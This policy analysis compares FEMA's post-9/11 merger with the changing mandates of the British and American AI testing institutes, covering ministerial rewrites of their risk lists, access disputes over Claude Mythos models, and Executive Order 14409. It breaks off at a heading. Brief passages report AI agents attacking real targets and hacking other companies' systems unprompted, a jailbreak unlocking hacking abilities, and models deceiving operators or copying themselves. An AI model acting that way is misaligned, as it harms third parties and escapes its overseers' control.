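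Some of the evidence directly links gaps in preparation for natural disasters to the focus on terrorism. Federal funding rules required a terrorist scenario in almost all of the about 50 exercises Alabama held each year. The department refused a request from the homeland security director of New Orleans for money to buy cheap flat-bottomed boats for flood rescues. In Government Executive's *Lawmakers may fight for FEMA's freedom* (2005), Jane Bullock, FEMA's chief of staff under President Clinton, argued that states could not do their share to limit damage from natural disasters while they had to spend security grants on terrorism.

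The department's defenders also had evidence. Congressional auditors found in July 2005 that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted local emergency services to have were useful for both terrorist attacks and other disasters. Officials said cities could buy equipment for natural disasters as long as it would also help in an attack. FEMA was losing experienced staff partly because many had reached retirement age. And Katrina was so large that FEMA's response failed in some places, even though in other respects it was the agency's biggest ever.

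Brown also said FEMA had lost $80 million from its operating budget in 2003 and $90 million in 2004. The department denied that these were cuts, but it gave the committee a breakdown that adds up to nearly the same total. About $82 million went to setting up and running the new department, including $31 million left over from the 2002 Winter Olympics. Another $43 million paid for audits of disaster spending. About $44 million went to preparedness work that had moved elsewhere or to a shortfall in transport security. By this count, FEMA lost more money to the overheads of the merger than to terrorism programmes.

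The case that terrorism displaced disaster work is therefore strongest for grants and exercises, where federal rules openly favoured terrorism. It is weaker for FEMA's own staff and budget, which suffered at least as much from the reorganisation, mainly through the transfer of work to another body. In July 2005 Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced that the rest of FEMA's preparedness work would move as well, but that transfer began only in October, after Katrina, so it cannot explain the response to the hurricane.

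Congress reversed much of this in the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act of 2006. Eight of the 15 bills introduced by that July would have made FEMA independent again, but the act kept it in the department. The act also returned most preparedness work to FEMA and barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions without a new law. That made disaster work a protected duty, meaning a task that an agency's superiors cannot legally cut without following a stated procedure. Jenkins, a director at the congressional audit office, testified that the act also gave FEMA a new mission and new leadership posts. In further testimony in 2007, Jenkins still listed unclear leadership roles and missing response capabilities among FEMA's problems.

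The lesson about overheads may be the most useful one for an AI institute. An institute that changes its host department, as Britain's did in July 2026, can lose money and experienced people because of the move, whatever ministers think of its purposes. FEMA's trouble with separated functions applies less directly, because a disaster agency has to plan and respond with the same people, while an institute can hand a finished report to a regulator. The handover becomes harder when the regulator wants to repeat the test.

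### Did the merger weaken older duties on purpose?

In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) explained the merger politically. They argued that politicians fight over the structure of agencies because it affects how agencies interpret the law and which duties they put first. President Bush at first opposed a new department, then proposed a very large one. It took in agencies with many duties unrelated to terrorism and gave them security work without enough extra money, so they had to fund it by cutting their older work. A president who disliked some of the older regulatory work could therefore shrink it without asking Congress to repeal anything.

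The argument does fit part of the record. Disaster relief laws stayed in force while FEMA's capacity declined, and Cuellar, in *Hidden Environmental and Regulatory Implications of Homeland Security*, describes similar pressure on the Coast Guard's environmental and safety work. There is also some evidence that Congress lost influence relative to the president. *The Political Economy of FEMA* found that after the merger, states important to the president's political fortunes still received more disaster declarations, but states with members on FEMA's oversight committees no longer received more disaster spending. A Mercatus Center policy comment attributes that change to extra layers of bureaucracy and overlapping oversight, which any large merger could produce.

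The evidence on intent is weaker. Bush's original plan would have put all terrorism preparedness inside FEMA, but Congress divided the work. The government also had a plain reason to reorganise. Perrow (2006) criticises the result in *The Disaster after 9/11*, but accepts that the attacks suggested future ones on a scale the government had few institutions to handle.

The FBI is a useful comparison because it stayed in the Justice Department instead of joining the new department, yet its effort on traditional crime still fell by a third. A merger can hide a shift in duties, but a strong enough order from the top causes such a shift even without a merger.

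The mechanism Cohen and colleagues describe matters most where a law lists an agency's duties and politicians want to avoid a vote on them. Ministers need it less when they can change an institute's focus by press release, as British ministers did in 2025. But if a parliament wrote public-safety testing into law, a minister could still leave that testing short of money by giving the institute security duties without funding them.

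### Regulators with several purposes

Two agencies are a small sample, and both became famous because something went wrong. Carrigan's doctoral thesis, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), compared 144 federal agencies. The White House budget office had rated 1,062 of their programmes between 2002 and 2008, partly on whether they met their goals. Carrigan averaged these results for each agency on a scale from 0 to 100, giving more weight to programmes with larger budgets.

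In the Bush administration's ratings, the 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work scored 47.9 on average, while the other 106, which only regulated or did no regulation, scored 56.9. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan adjusted for each agency's funding and political leaning. Adjusting for political leaning matters because the ratings tended to favour agencies with a conservative reputation.

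Inside the mixed agencies, though, regulatory programmes and other programmes scored nearly the same, at 49.0 and 48.2. If one particular purpose usually displaced the other, the scores should have differed. The result fits better with the theory of unclear missions, in which an agency with several tasks does less well at all of them. A staff survey gives that theory some support. In mixed agencies, 29% of employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's goals, compared with about 32% elsewhere. This difference explained only part of the gap in performance.

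Equal averages do not rule out displacement in particular agencies, since regulation may lose priority in some and gain it in others. A programme that has lost half its staff can also score well if its goals have shrunk too. Because the comparison is between existing agencies, those that governments gave several purposes may already have had harder jobs.

A more basic obstacle to applying Carrigan's result to AI institutes is that most of them do not regulate anyone. Even with a dual mandate, they would have counted in Carrigan's study as agencies that do not mix regulation with other work. Carrigan also tested other combinations, such as research with other programmes, and most had no clear effect on performance.

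A follow-up article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. Security evaluation and public-safety work don't conflict in this way, because both look for faults in a developer's product, but promoting the developer's industry conflicts with both. On this evidence, the American institute's duties on competitiveness are a bigger risk to its testing than a combined security and public-safety mandate would be.

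Carrigan's main case study also suggests that separation does not always protect a weaker purpose. The Minerals Management Service regulated offshore drilling, collected royalties and leased drilling sites until the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010. According to a GW Regulatory Studies Center review of the book, the service kept royalties and safety regulation so far apart that the two sides coordinated badly, and royalty collection suffered the most. Safety staff worked much more closely with the staff who leased sites. Carrigan found more danger of neglect there, but traced it to years of political and public pressure for oil, which could influence safety work through the combined structure.

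Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, add that managers can soften or worsen the effects of a formal structure by choosing where teams are located, what mix of professions to hire and which systems teams share. This probably applies well to an institute of a few hundred people, where one manager can decide whether the staff who test for hacking and the researchers who study users ever work together.

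### When security money protects the public

Security funding can also build capacity that serves both purposes. For example, a health department needs many of the same staff, supplies and plans to hand out antibiotics after an anthrax attack as to vaccinate a city against influenza. The federal security grants for 2006 covered mass preventive treatment, extra hospital capacity and the distribution of medical supplies, all of which the Department of Homeland Security classed as useful for handling both terrorism and other emergencies. The department also allowed states to spend the money on pandemic influenza if the work built capabilities related to terrorism as well.

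These rules show only what states could buy. Better performance by a health department in an epidemic would be stronger evidence. Equipment that is useful for both purposes in principle can still be best suited to the emergency its buyers had in mind, and Katrina is an example. In fiscal year 2004, grants paid for $925 million of communications equipment meant to let different emergency services talk to one another. Chertoff told the House committee that the problem in Katrina was more basic, because wind, flooding and power cuts had knocked out many systems.

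In an AI institute, the same condition would cover shared testing software but not a year-long study of distressed teenagers. Like the boats in New Orleans, the study would need funding on its own merits.

Politicians have also used the word "security" to expand public protection. President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Federal Security Agency in 1939, and it came to house social insurance, public health and the regulation of food and drugs. Cuéllar (2009), in *‘Securing’ the Nation*, argued that presidents and officials used the vagueness of "security" to win political support for welfare and regulation. Here superiors reinterpreted a mandate to favour public protection. Britain's decision to treat fraud and child abuse images as AI security risks had a similar effect on a smaller scale, but the tactic helps address only the harms that ministers are willing to call security risks.

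## Britain: narrowing the list of risks

British ministers have written AISI's list of risks twice, and neither version needed a vote in Parliament. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the first in a policy paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Keir Starmer's Labour government published the second in the press release of 14 February 2025 that renamed the institute.

The 2023 paper gave AISI the mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It named four areas for the first evaluations:

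- help that a model could give to someone planning a cyberattack, a weapon or a disinformation campaign
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased answers and discrimination
- weaknesses in a model's safeguards
- loss of control, for example over a model that deceives its operators or copies itself

Studying effects on society is public-safety work, and the paper described in some detail how AISI could do it. AISI could examine models after release as well as before, using incident reports and data on how people used them. It might also help set up a way for academics and the public to report harm from AI products.

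### Additions, exclusions and omissions

| Risk | November 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons | Included | Included |
| Fraud | Not named, though "cyber-criminality" was | Included |
| Child sexual abuse images | Not named | Included |
| Bias | Included | Excluded |
| Freedom of speech | Not named | Excluded |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Not named |
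| Psychological harm, loss of privacy | Included | Not named |
| Loss of control | Included | Not named |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology also tied AISI more closely to security bodies. AISI would assess risks with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's research arm, and build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre. The 2023 paper had already promised to draw on defence and security specialists, but the criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office, was new.

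The risks the table shows as omitted matter less than those explicitly excluded. Loss of control, which had been omitted, returned within ten days, when Kyle wrote to a Commons committee that AISI should also prepare for risks from the models themselves. The same letter repeated that AISI would not focus on bias.

The change gave protection against crime a larger place in AISI's work. Because fraud is a crime, tricking a pensioner with a cloned voice now clearly falls within the institute's scope, but bias, such as a chatbot marking down a job applicant for having a foreign name, does not. The press release neither mentions nor excludes lonely users' dependence on chatbots.

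The two texts also use the word "security" differently. In 2023 the government defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, such as the theft of a model. "AI safety" was broader, covering all deliberate and accidental harms, including psychological, social and economic ones. A terrorist who used a chatbot to make a weapon was a safety problem under those definitions. The renaming therefore replaced a word that covered both of AISI's purposes with one that now mostly suggests attackers.

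The AI Security Institute's one-sentence mission has also changed. It is now "to equip governments with a scientific understanding" of the risks of advanced AI. The stated audience is governments, whereas the 2023 paper included a commitment to share findings with the public too. The new wording doesn't favour either security testing or public-safety work.

### Was the focus always security?

The government argued that little had changed. In the press release, Kyle promised that AISI's work "won't change", and its chairman, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security "from the start". In a written statement to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025), Kyle also said that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on".

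AISI's early work is good evidence for this. Ministers launched the institute at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* focused on misuse and loss of control, and left bias and misinformation mainly to existing international forums. In May 2024 AISI published its first technical results, which covered hacking, chemistry, biology, autonomous agents and safeguards. No blog post title from before the renaming mentions bias or discrimination.

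However, Hogarth's claim misdescribes the mandate. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* promised research on all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. AISI partly acted on that promise. In early 2024 it announced that Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, would lead its work on societal impacts. Later that year it offered outside researchers grants of up to £200,000 for work on "systemic" safety, meaning the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI.

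So Kyle's promise was nearly true for bias, because AISI had published little or nothing on it. AISI mainly lost the option to start work on it.

The renaming still drew criticism. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) mentions a backlash from Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* collected other reactions, including the technology site The Register's sarcastic remark that readers could enjoy racist AI as long as they didn't use it for terrorism or sex crimes. Commenters on AISI's LinkedIn page objected that safety covers more than security.

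Kyle answered that his department would deal with bias in other ways. In his letter he named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of tools to counter discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, meaning checks that help organisations adopt AI responsibly. The government was therefore moving work on bias elsewhere as well as rewriting the institute's mandate.

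This was a poor substitute for AISI. The letter did not offer either programme AISI's access to unreleased models, and the department lasted only until July 2026. The UK government fact sheet on the department's break-up doesn't mention bias or AI assurance, so it doesn't show which minister is now responsible for biased models.

### Harms with a clear perpetrator

One defence of the narrower list is that a security institute should study deliberate harms. Kyle came close to this view when he promised protection from people who would "use AI against our institutions, democratic values, and way of life".

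Such a limit has practical reasons behind it. As explained in the 2023 paper, only governments can test for some national-security risks, because the tests require secret knowledge. Universities can study bias without such knowledge. Almost everyone agrees that a nerve agent is harmful, but people disagree about which chatbot answers are biased, and an institute that ruled on such disputes might lose the trust of the next government. A small team with a short testing window also benefits from covering fewer subjects.

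But universities seldom see a model before its release, so they usually find bias only after millions of people are using the product. A rule that covered only harms with a perpetrator would also exclude some of the risks that AISI takes most seriously. In its July 2026 hacking exercise, agents attacked a public software project without being told to. AISI could not have studied that behaviour if it were limited to intended harms.

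The government has also applied the perpetrator rule inconsistently. It kept loss of control, which may have no human perpetrator, and excluded bias, which sometimes has one, such as when a company deliberately builds a discriminatory system. The list looks more like a division between harms that ministers were comfortable calling serious and politically disputed ones. Leaving out disputed harms may be a sensible way to protect a young institute, but it is a different reason from the lack of a perpetrator, and it is easier for critics to challenge.

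### Research on users after the renaming

Three months after the renaming, AISI published a research agenda with six areas of risk. *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, lists them as cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. AISI defined human influence as the risk that AI will "manipulate, persuade, deceive, or imperceptibly influence humans". Societal resilience covers risks that arise as people and businesses adopt AI widely.

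These last two areas cover much of what the 2023 paper called societal impacts. They remain, which is the best evidence for Kyle's claim that the work would not change.

The Societal Resilience team has described its task in terms of public safety. In a July 2025 post, the AI Security Institute said the team was set up to address problems including chatbots that had influenced young people towards self-harm and AI tools that were undermining learning in schools. Neither example involves an attacker. The institute's website puts the post in the same category as one on criminal misuse, so the institute doesn't neatly separate public safety from criminal misuse.

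The criminal misuse team took longer to form than its announcement suggested. In July 2025, nearly five months after the press release, the AI Security Institute (AISI) was still advertising for someone to lead the work. AISI's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* set out the team's approach that month. In December AISI published a post on child sexual abuse images, and in early 2026 it published a method for testing how far models can help with fraud.

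The table below compares the blog posts AISI published before and after the renaming. It counts posts on the AI Security Institute list as of 17 November 2026. The subject rows are based on words in the post titles, and the "Human Influence" row is based on AISI's own label. The table excludes research papers without a blog post.

| Posts | February 2024 to 10 February 2025 | March 2025 to October 2026 |
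|---|---|---|
| All posts | 25 | 72 |
| Labelled "Human Influence" | 1 | 4 |
| "Cyber" in the title, except one on fraud and cybercrime | 0 | 9 |
| Fraud, child abuse images or crime in general | 0 | 3 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |

The Human Influence team published four posts in the 20 months after the renaming, compared with one in the year before it. Its share of all posts rose from 4% to just under 6%. One post more or fewer would noticeably change these figures, but there is no sign that the team stopped publishing.

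Hacking research grew only after the renaming. All nine "cyber" titles date from 2026, and none appeared in the ten months after Kyle's speech. If the new mandate alone had caused the growth, some of it should have appeared sooner. A more likely explanation is that models became much better at hacking, which made the results more urgent for ministers and easier to express as a score. The Human Influence team published two posts in 2025 and two in the first ten months of 2026, so by this measure its output did not fall as hacking work grew.

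The team studies ordinary use of AI as well as deliberate manipulation. Before the renaming, it asked whether people wanted AI to behave more like a human. In September 2025 it published "Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?", a large study of people who used chatbots for political information. Misinformation was one of the subjects named at AISI's launch, and the exclusion of "freedom of speech" evidently did not stop this research. In December, *Science* published the team's experiments on what makes a chatbot persuasive.

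In 2026 the team found that the way users phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters them. It also released a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked. The test covers five languages and both text and speech. Both studies concern how a product behaves, whether or not a criminal is involved.

Emotional reliance has had less attention. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that over a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or company, and described early signs of an emotional effect on users. That figure helps estimate how many people could be at risk, but finding out how many of them chatbots harm would require following users over time.

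The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists the manipulation of human behaviour among AISI's main subjects, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Manipulation is the easiest part of public-safety work to present as a security issue, because a foreign state might use the same techniques as a carelessly designed product. Discrimination in hiring is harder to present that way.

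### Budgets, staff and control

AISI began with much of the money and all the research staff of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The founding paper promised to match the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, as long as AISI could show that it still needed the money. According to Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026), the government allotted AISI £240 million in 2025, and the institute's annual budget is about £66 million. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the American institute's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's.

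The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that ministers announced another £120 million in October 2026. The rest of the package suggests that they were mainly concerned with security. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) lists £165 million for biosecurity, £154 million for cyber defences and £40 million for a unit to investigate incidents involving AI agents. The main item about ordinary life, listed in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), was only £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. AISI's own share could support either purpose, but ministers justified the package by citing cyberattacks, biological threats and other dangers from AI.

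AISI had hired 23 technical researchers by February 2024 and hoped to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year. By May it had more than 30. These figures are only a rough guide because they do not separate security specialists from researchers on societal impacts.

Control over priorities is easier to trace because ministers have been open about it. In his February 2025 letter, Kyle wrote that he had "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing both open and closed models. The instruction serves both security and public safety, since criminals and ordinary users can download an open model. But it shows that ministers can easily change AISI's tasks, adding them by letter and removing them by press release.

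Since the July 2026 reshuffle, AISI has been in the same department as the officials who run AI strategy and encourage public bodies to adopt AI. Judging by Carrigan's evidence about agencies that both support and restrain an industry, this could create conflicts for security evaluation as well as public-safety work. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, but not in the culture department, which handles online safety.

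In September 2026 the chair of the Commons business committee complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had only that month answered a July request for a meeting, and had proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). A slow reply is weak evidence of anything more than a busy office, but a committee that cannot question the director has little chance of finding out whether work on users is losing staff.

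The prime minister has more influence. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham asked AISI to publish its letter about AI capabilities outpacing human control. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI. This involvement gives AISI's warnings a direct route to the top of government and helped this one reach the public, but it also means publication can depend on what the prime minister finds useful.

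### Access to American models

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so AISI depends on foreign companies, mostly American, for the models it tests. That dependence became a public problem in September 2026.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a small group of approved partners. AISI had not tested it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* noted that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. De Zoete told MPs that no organisation outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*.

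That explanation is incomplete. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the earlier Mythos 5 had also been limited to selected American organisations after a government review, yet AISI could test it. In AISI's July exercise, between the two releases, Mythos 5 agents attacked real targets. Anthropic then paused some outside hacking evaluations. It is unclear whether that pause affected the decision on Mythos 5.1.

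Anthropic reported severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's simulated runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5. AISI had encountered this problem itself but could not test the reported improvement before the launch.

Later that month, the dispute widened from one company to the American government. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. An American official said this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency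 concerns* (2026) reports that some in Britain feared only the American government would test frontier models.

In October Narayan announced that AISI could again test the most powerful models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a Telegraph report that he had lobbied for the change, while Narayan partly credited a summit with King Charles. He named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, whereas the White House request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. When journalists asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

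The dispute threatened security evaluation more than public-safety work. Testing a model for dangerous hacking abilities is most useful before release, while there is still time to fix the model or warn the owners of vulnerable systems. Researchers who study how chatbots affect people can often use the version on sale, which an American agency cannot easily keep from them. Mythos 5.1 wasn't on general sale, so few ordinary users could have been harmed by talking to it.

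Over time, the dependence could indirectly weaken public-safety work. If ministers have to keep persuading Washington to share models, AISI has a reason to favour research that American agencies value, such as the joint British and American test in July 2026 of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Work on distressed teenagers gives Britain less to offer in return. This is still only a risk, because the dispute is too recent to have changed what AISI publishes.

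### A promised law

AISI has no statutory basis. In January 2025 the government promised to give it one, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Four weeks later, Kyle changed the list of risks by press release.

The government then became less committed to the promise. In July 2025 an MP asked whether ministers planned to give AISI statutory powers. In the reply, *AI Security Institute*, Clark (2025) did not commit to any and argued that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use. There was still no government bill by September 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A backbench bill to prohibit superintelligent AI was before the Commons, but it lacked government support and had little chance of becoming law.

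Two parliamentary committees have since called for legislation. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* describes a September 2026 report that proposed an independent oversight body that could punish companies. Because that committee was concerned with human rights, its plan would make discrimination part of a public body's work again, though not necessarily AISI's.

In November the Commons business committee proposed an AI Safety and Security Bill. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, AISI would provide technical evidence and a separate regulator could demand independent checks or stop a release. The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models. Such a power would help AISI with a reluctant developer, but it would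 be less useful if the American government told American companies not to comply.

Ministers have been less specific. In October, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary", and the government said it would consider how to report serious AI incidents. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no duty on developers.

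A statute would not automatically protect AISI's work on harms to users. The legislation promised in January 2025 was meant to strengthen voluntary cooperation with developers, and a law could do that without listing any risks. If Parliament had written the four areas from 2023 into law, Kyle would have needed a new act to remove bias from the list. The business committee's proposal comes closest to this by asking for legal definitions of unacceptable harm. If those definitions covered discrimination or harm to children, a minister would find it harder to tell AISI to ignore those harms.

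## The United States: who controls the tests and their results

British ministers narrowed AISI's list of risks but let it keep running its own tests. The American government made a similar change to its institute's mandate in June 2025. But a year later it gave the main decisions about testing the most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. Officials also reportedly told the institute to stop publishing its assessments.

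### The mandate from 2023 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute began under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute survived and kept its old name for more than four months.

The institute's early aims included some public-safety work. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, said in March 2024 that its vision centred on reducing the risks of AI models. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* adds that she emphasised watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can recognise it.

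In November 2024 the institute set up and chaired the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* paired "national security and public safety" throughout, but the areas it listed were nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. "Public safety" here meant protecting people from attacks and disasters, and none of the listed areas covered harms such as a chatbot harming a teenager.

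In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick replaced these aims with six duties, listed in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The table compares these duties with what the institute had said or done before.

| Subject | 2023–24 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | Reducing the risks of models, marking AI-made content | Measuring and improving the security of AI systems, helping industry write voluntary standards |
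| Tests with developers | Safety evaluations agreed with OpenAI and Anthropic | Unclassified evaluations of risks to national security, focused on "demonstrable risks" |
| Competition | American leadership, as a general aim | Comparing American and adversary systems, tracking the adoption of foreign ones |
| Adversaries | Preventing them from misusing American AI | Looking for back doors and foreign influence in their systems |
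| Other agencies | The TRAINS taskforce | Developing tests with the defence, energy and homeland security departments, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies |
| Other countries | Working with allies, including on fair conditions for companies | Opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, securing American dominance of standards |

The autumn 2026 renaming did not change these duties. The text on NIST's website in late November repeated all six almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the new name followed an executive order telling agencies to write "super intelligence" in most official documents. The institute's written scope alone therefore does not show what happened to it between June 2025 and December 2026.

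Neither version defines "demonstrable risks", but the phrase probably leads staff to focus on dangers that a test can show today rather than more speculative ones. Harm to a chatbot's users can also be demonstrable, but the start of the same duty excludes it by limiting these evaluations to capabilities "that may pose risks to national security".

In practice, the limit changes as new evidence emerges. An agent escaping its operator's control might have seemed speculative in June 2025. By October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and the institute was helping to write guidance on such incidents.

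The institute's duty to examine adversaries' systems has led it to mention consumers after all. In September 2025 it evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. NIST warned that the models' security flaws and censorship might put consumers at risk, as well as app developers and national security. Lutnick presented the study as a contest of "American vs. adversary AI". The institute has no duty to look for risks to consumers in American chatbots.

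The institute's duty to oppose foreign regulation conflicts with its testing work. If its testers find that an American model readily helps with cyberattacks and publish the result, a foreign regulator can cite it in support of the rules the institute is supposed to argue against. Nobody has shown that this conflict has stopped a report, but it gives the institute's superiors a reason to prefer reports on Chinese models, in addition to any concern about security.

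### What the lack of a statute allowed

Congress had never written the institute's duties into law, so the executive branch could change them without a congressional vote. Trump revoked the 2023 order, and Lutnick announced the new duties in a press release. He did not have to explain why watermarking or public safety had dropped out of the text, and a consumer group that objected would have had little basis for a lawsuit. In early 2025, Lutnick could also have closed the institute without breaking any law.

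The rewritten mandate then changed the institute's contracts with developers. In May 2026 the institute, by then called CAISI, announced agreements with three more developers. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its existing partnerships to reflect the secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, although CAISI's written duty is to lead *unclassified* evaluations.

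According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, the institute's core work of checking advanced models for cyber, biological and chemical risks stayed largely the same in 2025. That fits the 2024 taskforce's list of subjects. As in Britain, the new text mostly closed off public-safety work that the institute had barely begun. Tom's Hardware also noted that draft bills to give the institute a permanent legal basis had not passed.

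### Executive Order 14409

The change in control came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in response to models such as Anthropic's Mythos. The order's text, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reproduces, gave officials 60 days to set up a process with these steps:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark that measures how good a model is at hacking. They consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary acting through the director of NIST.
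2. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and defence officials.
3. A developer may ask whether its unfinished model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
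4. The developer and the government choose those trusted partners together, so that they can strengthen their defences with the model before its wider release.

The order does not mention CAISI. NIST helps design the benchmark but is not among those the NSA's director consults about individual models. The National Law Review noted that NIST, traditionally the home of the government's AI benchmarks, now had only a consultative role.

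The process also covers less than CAISI's mandate because it measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model, and CAISI's own tests might be the only ones the government ran on it.

Other parts of the order do serve the public. CISA must make cybersecurity tools, and where appropriate the covered models themselves, easier to obtain for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The Treasury must form a clearinghouse that finds software flaws, checks them and coordinates the distribution of patches. Prosecutors must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, including under identity fraud and wire fraud laws. These measures protect people from attackers, but the order does not address harm from a product that works as its maker intended.

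The Congressional Research Service found several gaps in the order. A developer can decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find a problem. The order also provides no new funding.

### How voluntary the process is

The last sentence of Section 3 of the order states that nothing in the section authorises a licensing, preclearance or permit requirement for new models. Officials therefore cannot use this order to create one, but their powers under other laws are unchanged. This is narrower than a ban on mandatory licensing, which is how lawyers and reporters often describe the sentence.

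They used such powers ten days later, on 12 June, when Lutnick told Anthropic that it could not provide its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreign persons, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Expert Insights*. The concern was that a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards, exposed the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic fixed the problem and restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. The government also had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6.

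De Mooy (2026) concludes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that developers probably took part in the new reviews because resisting would have been worse for them. This is a guess about their motives, but a reasonable one, because a company that has just seen the government take a rival's model off the market for 19 days has a strong incentive to hand over its next model when asked.

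CAISI's parent department formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as only peripherally involved in that decision and in the one on GPT-5.6. Transformer thought CAISI had the right expertise and had been "sidelined".

### The August framework

An official confirmed to CBS News that officials had finished the details of the voluntary process by the beginning of August 2026 (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The official mentioned a meeting with companies but would not describe the contents.

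More than a month later, the White House had still not published the framework. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, asked it to do so. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it. Altman called the process "productive".

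This secrecy goes beyond the order, which classifies the benchmarking process but not the terms on which a company hands over a model, such as when the 30 days begin or what happens if the NSA wants longer. De Mooy argues that the handling of GPT-5.6 had already shown that these terms were undefined.

### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

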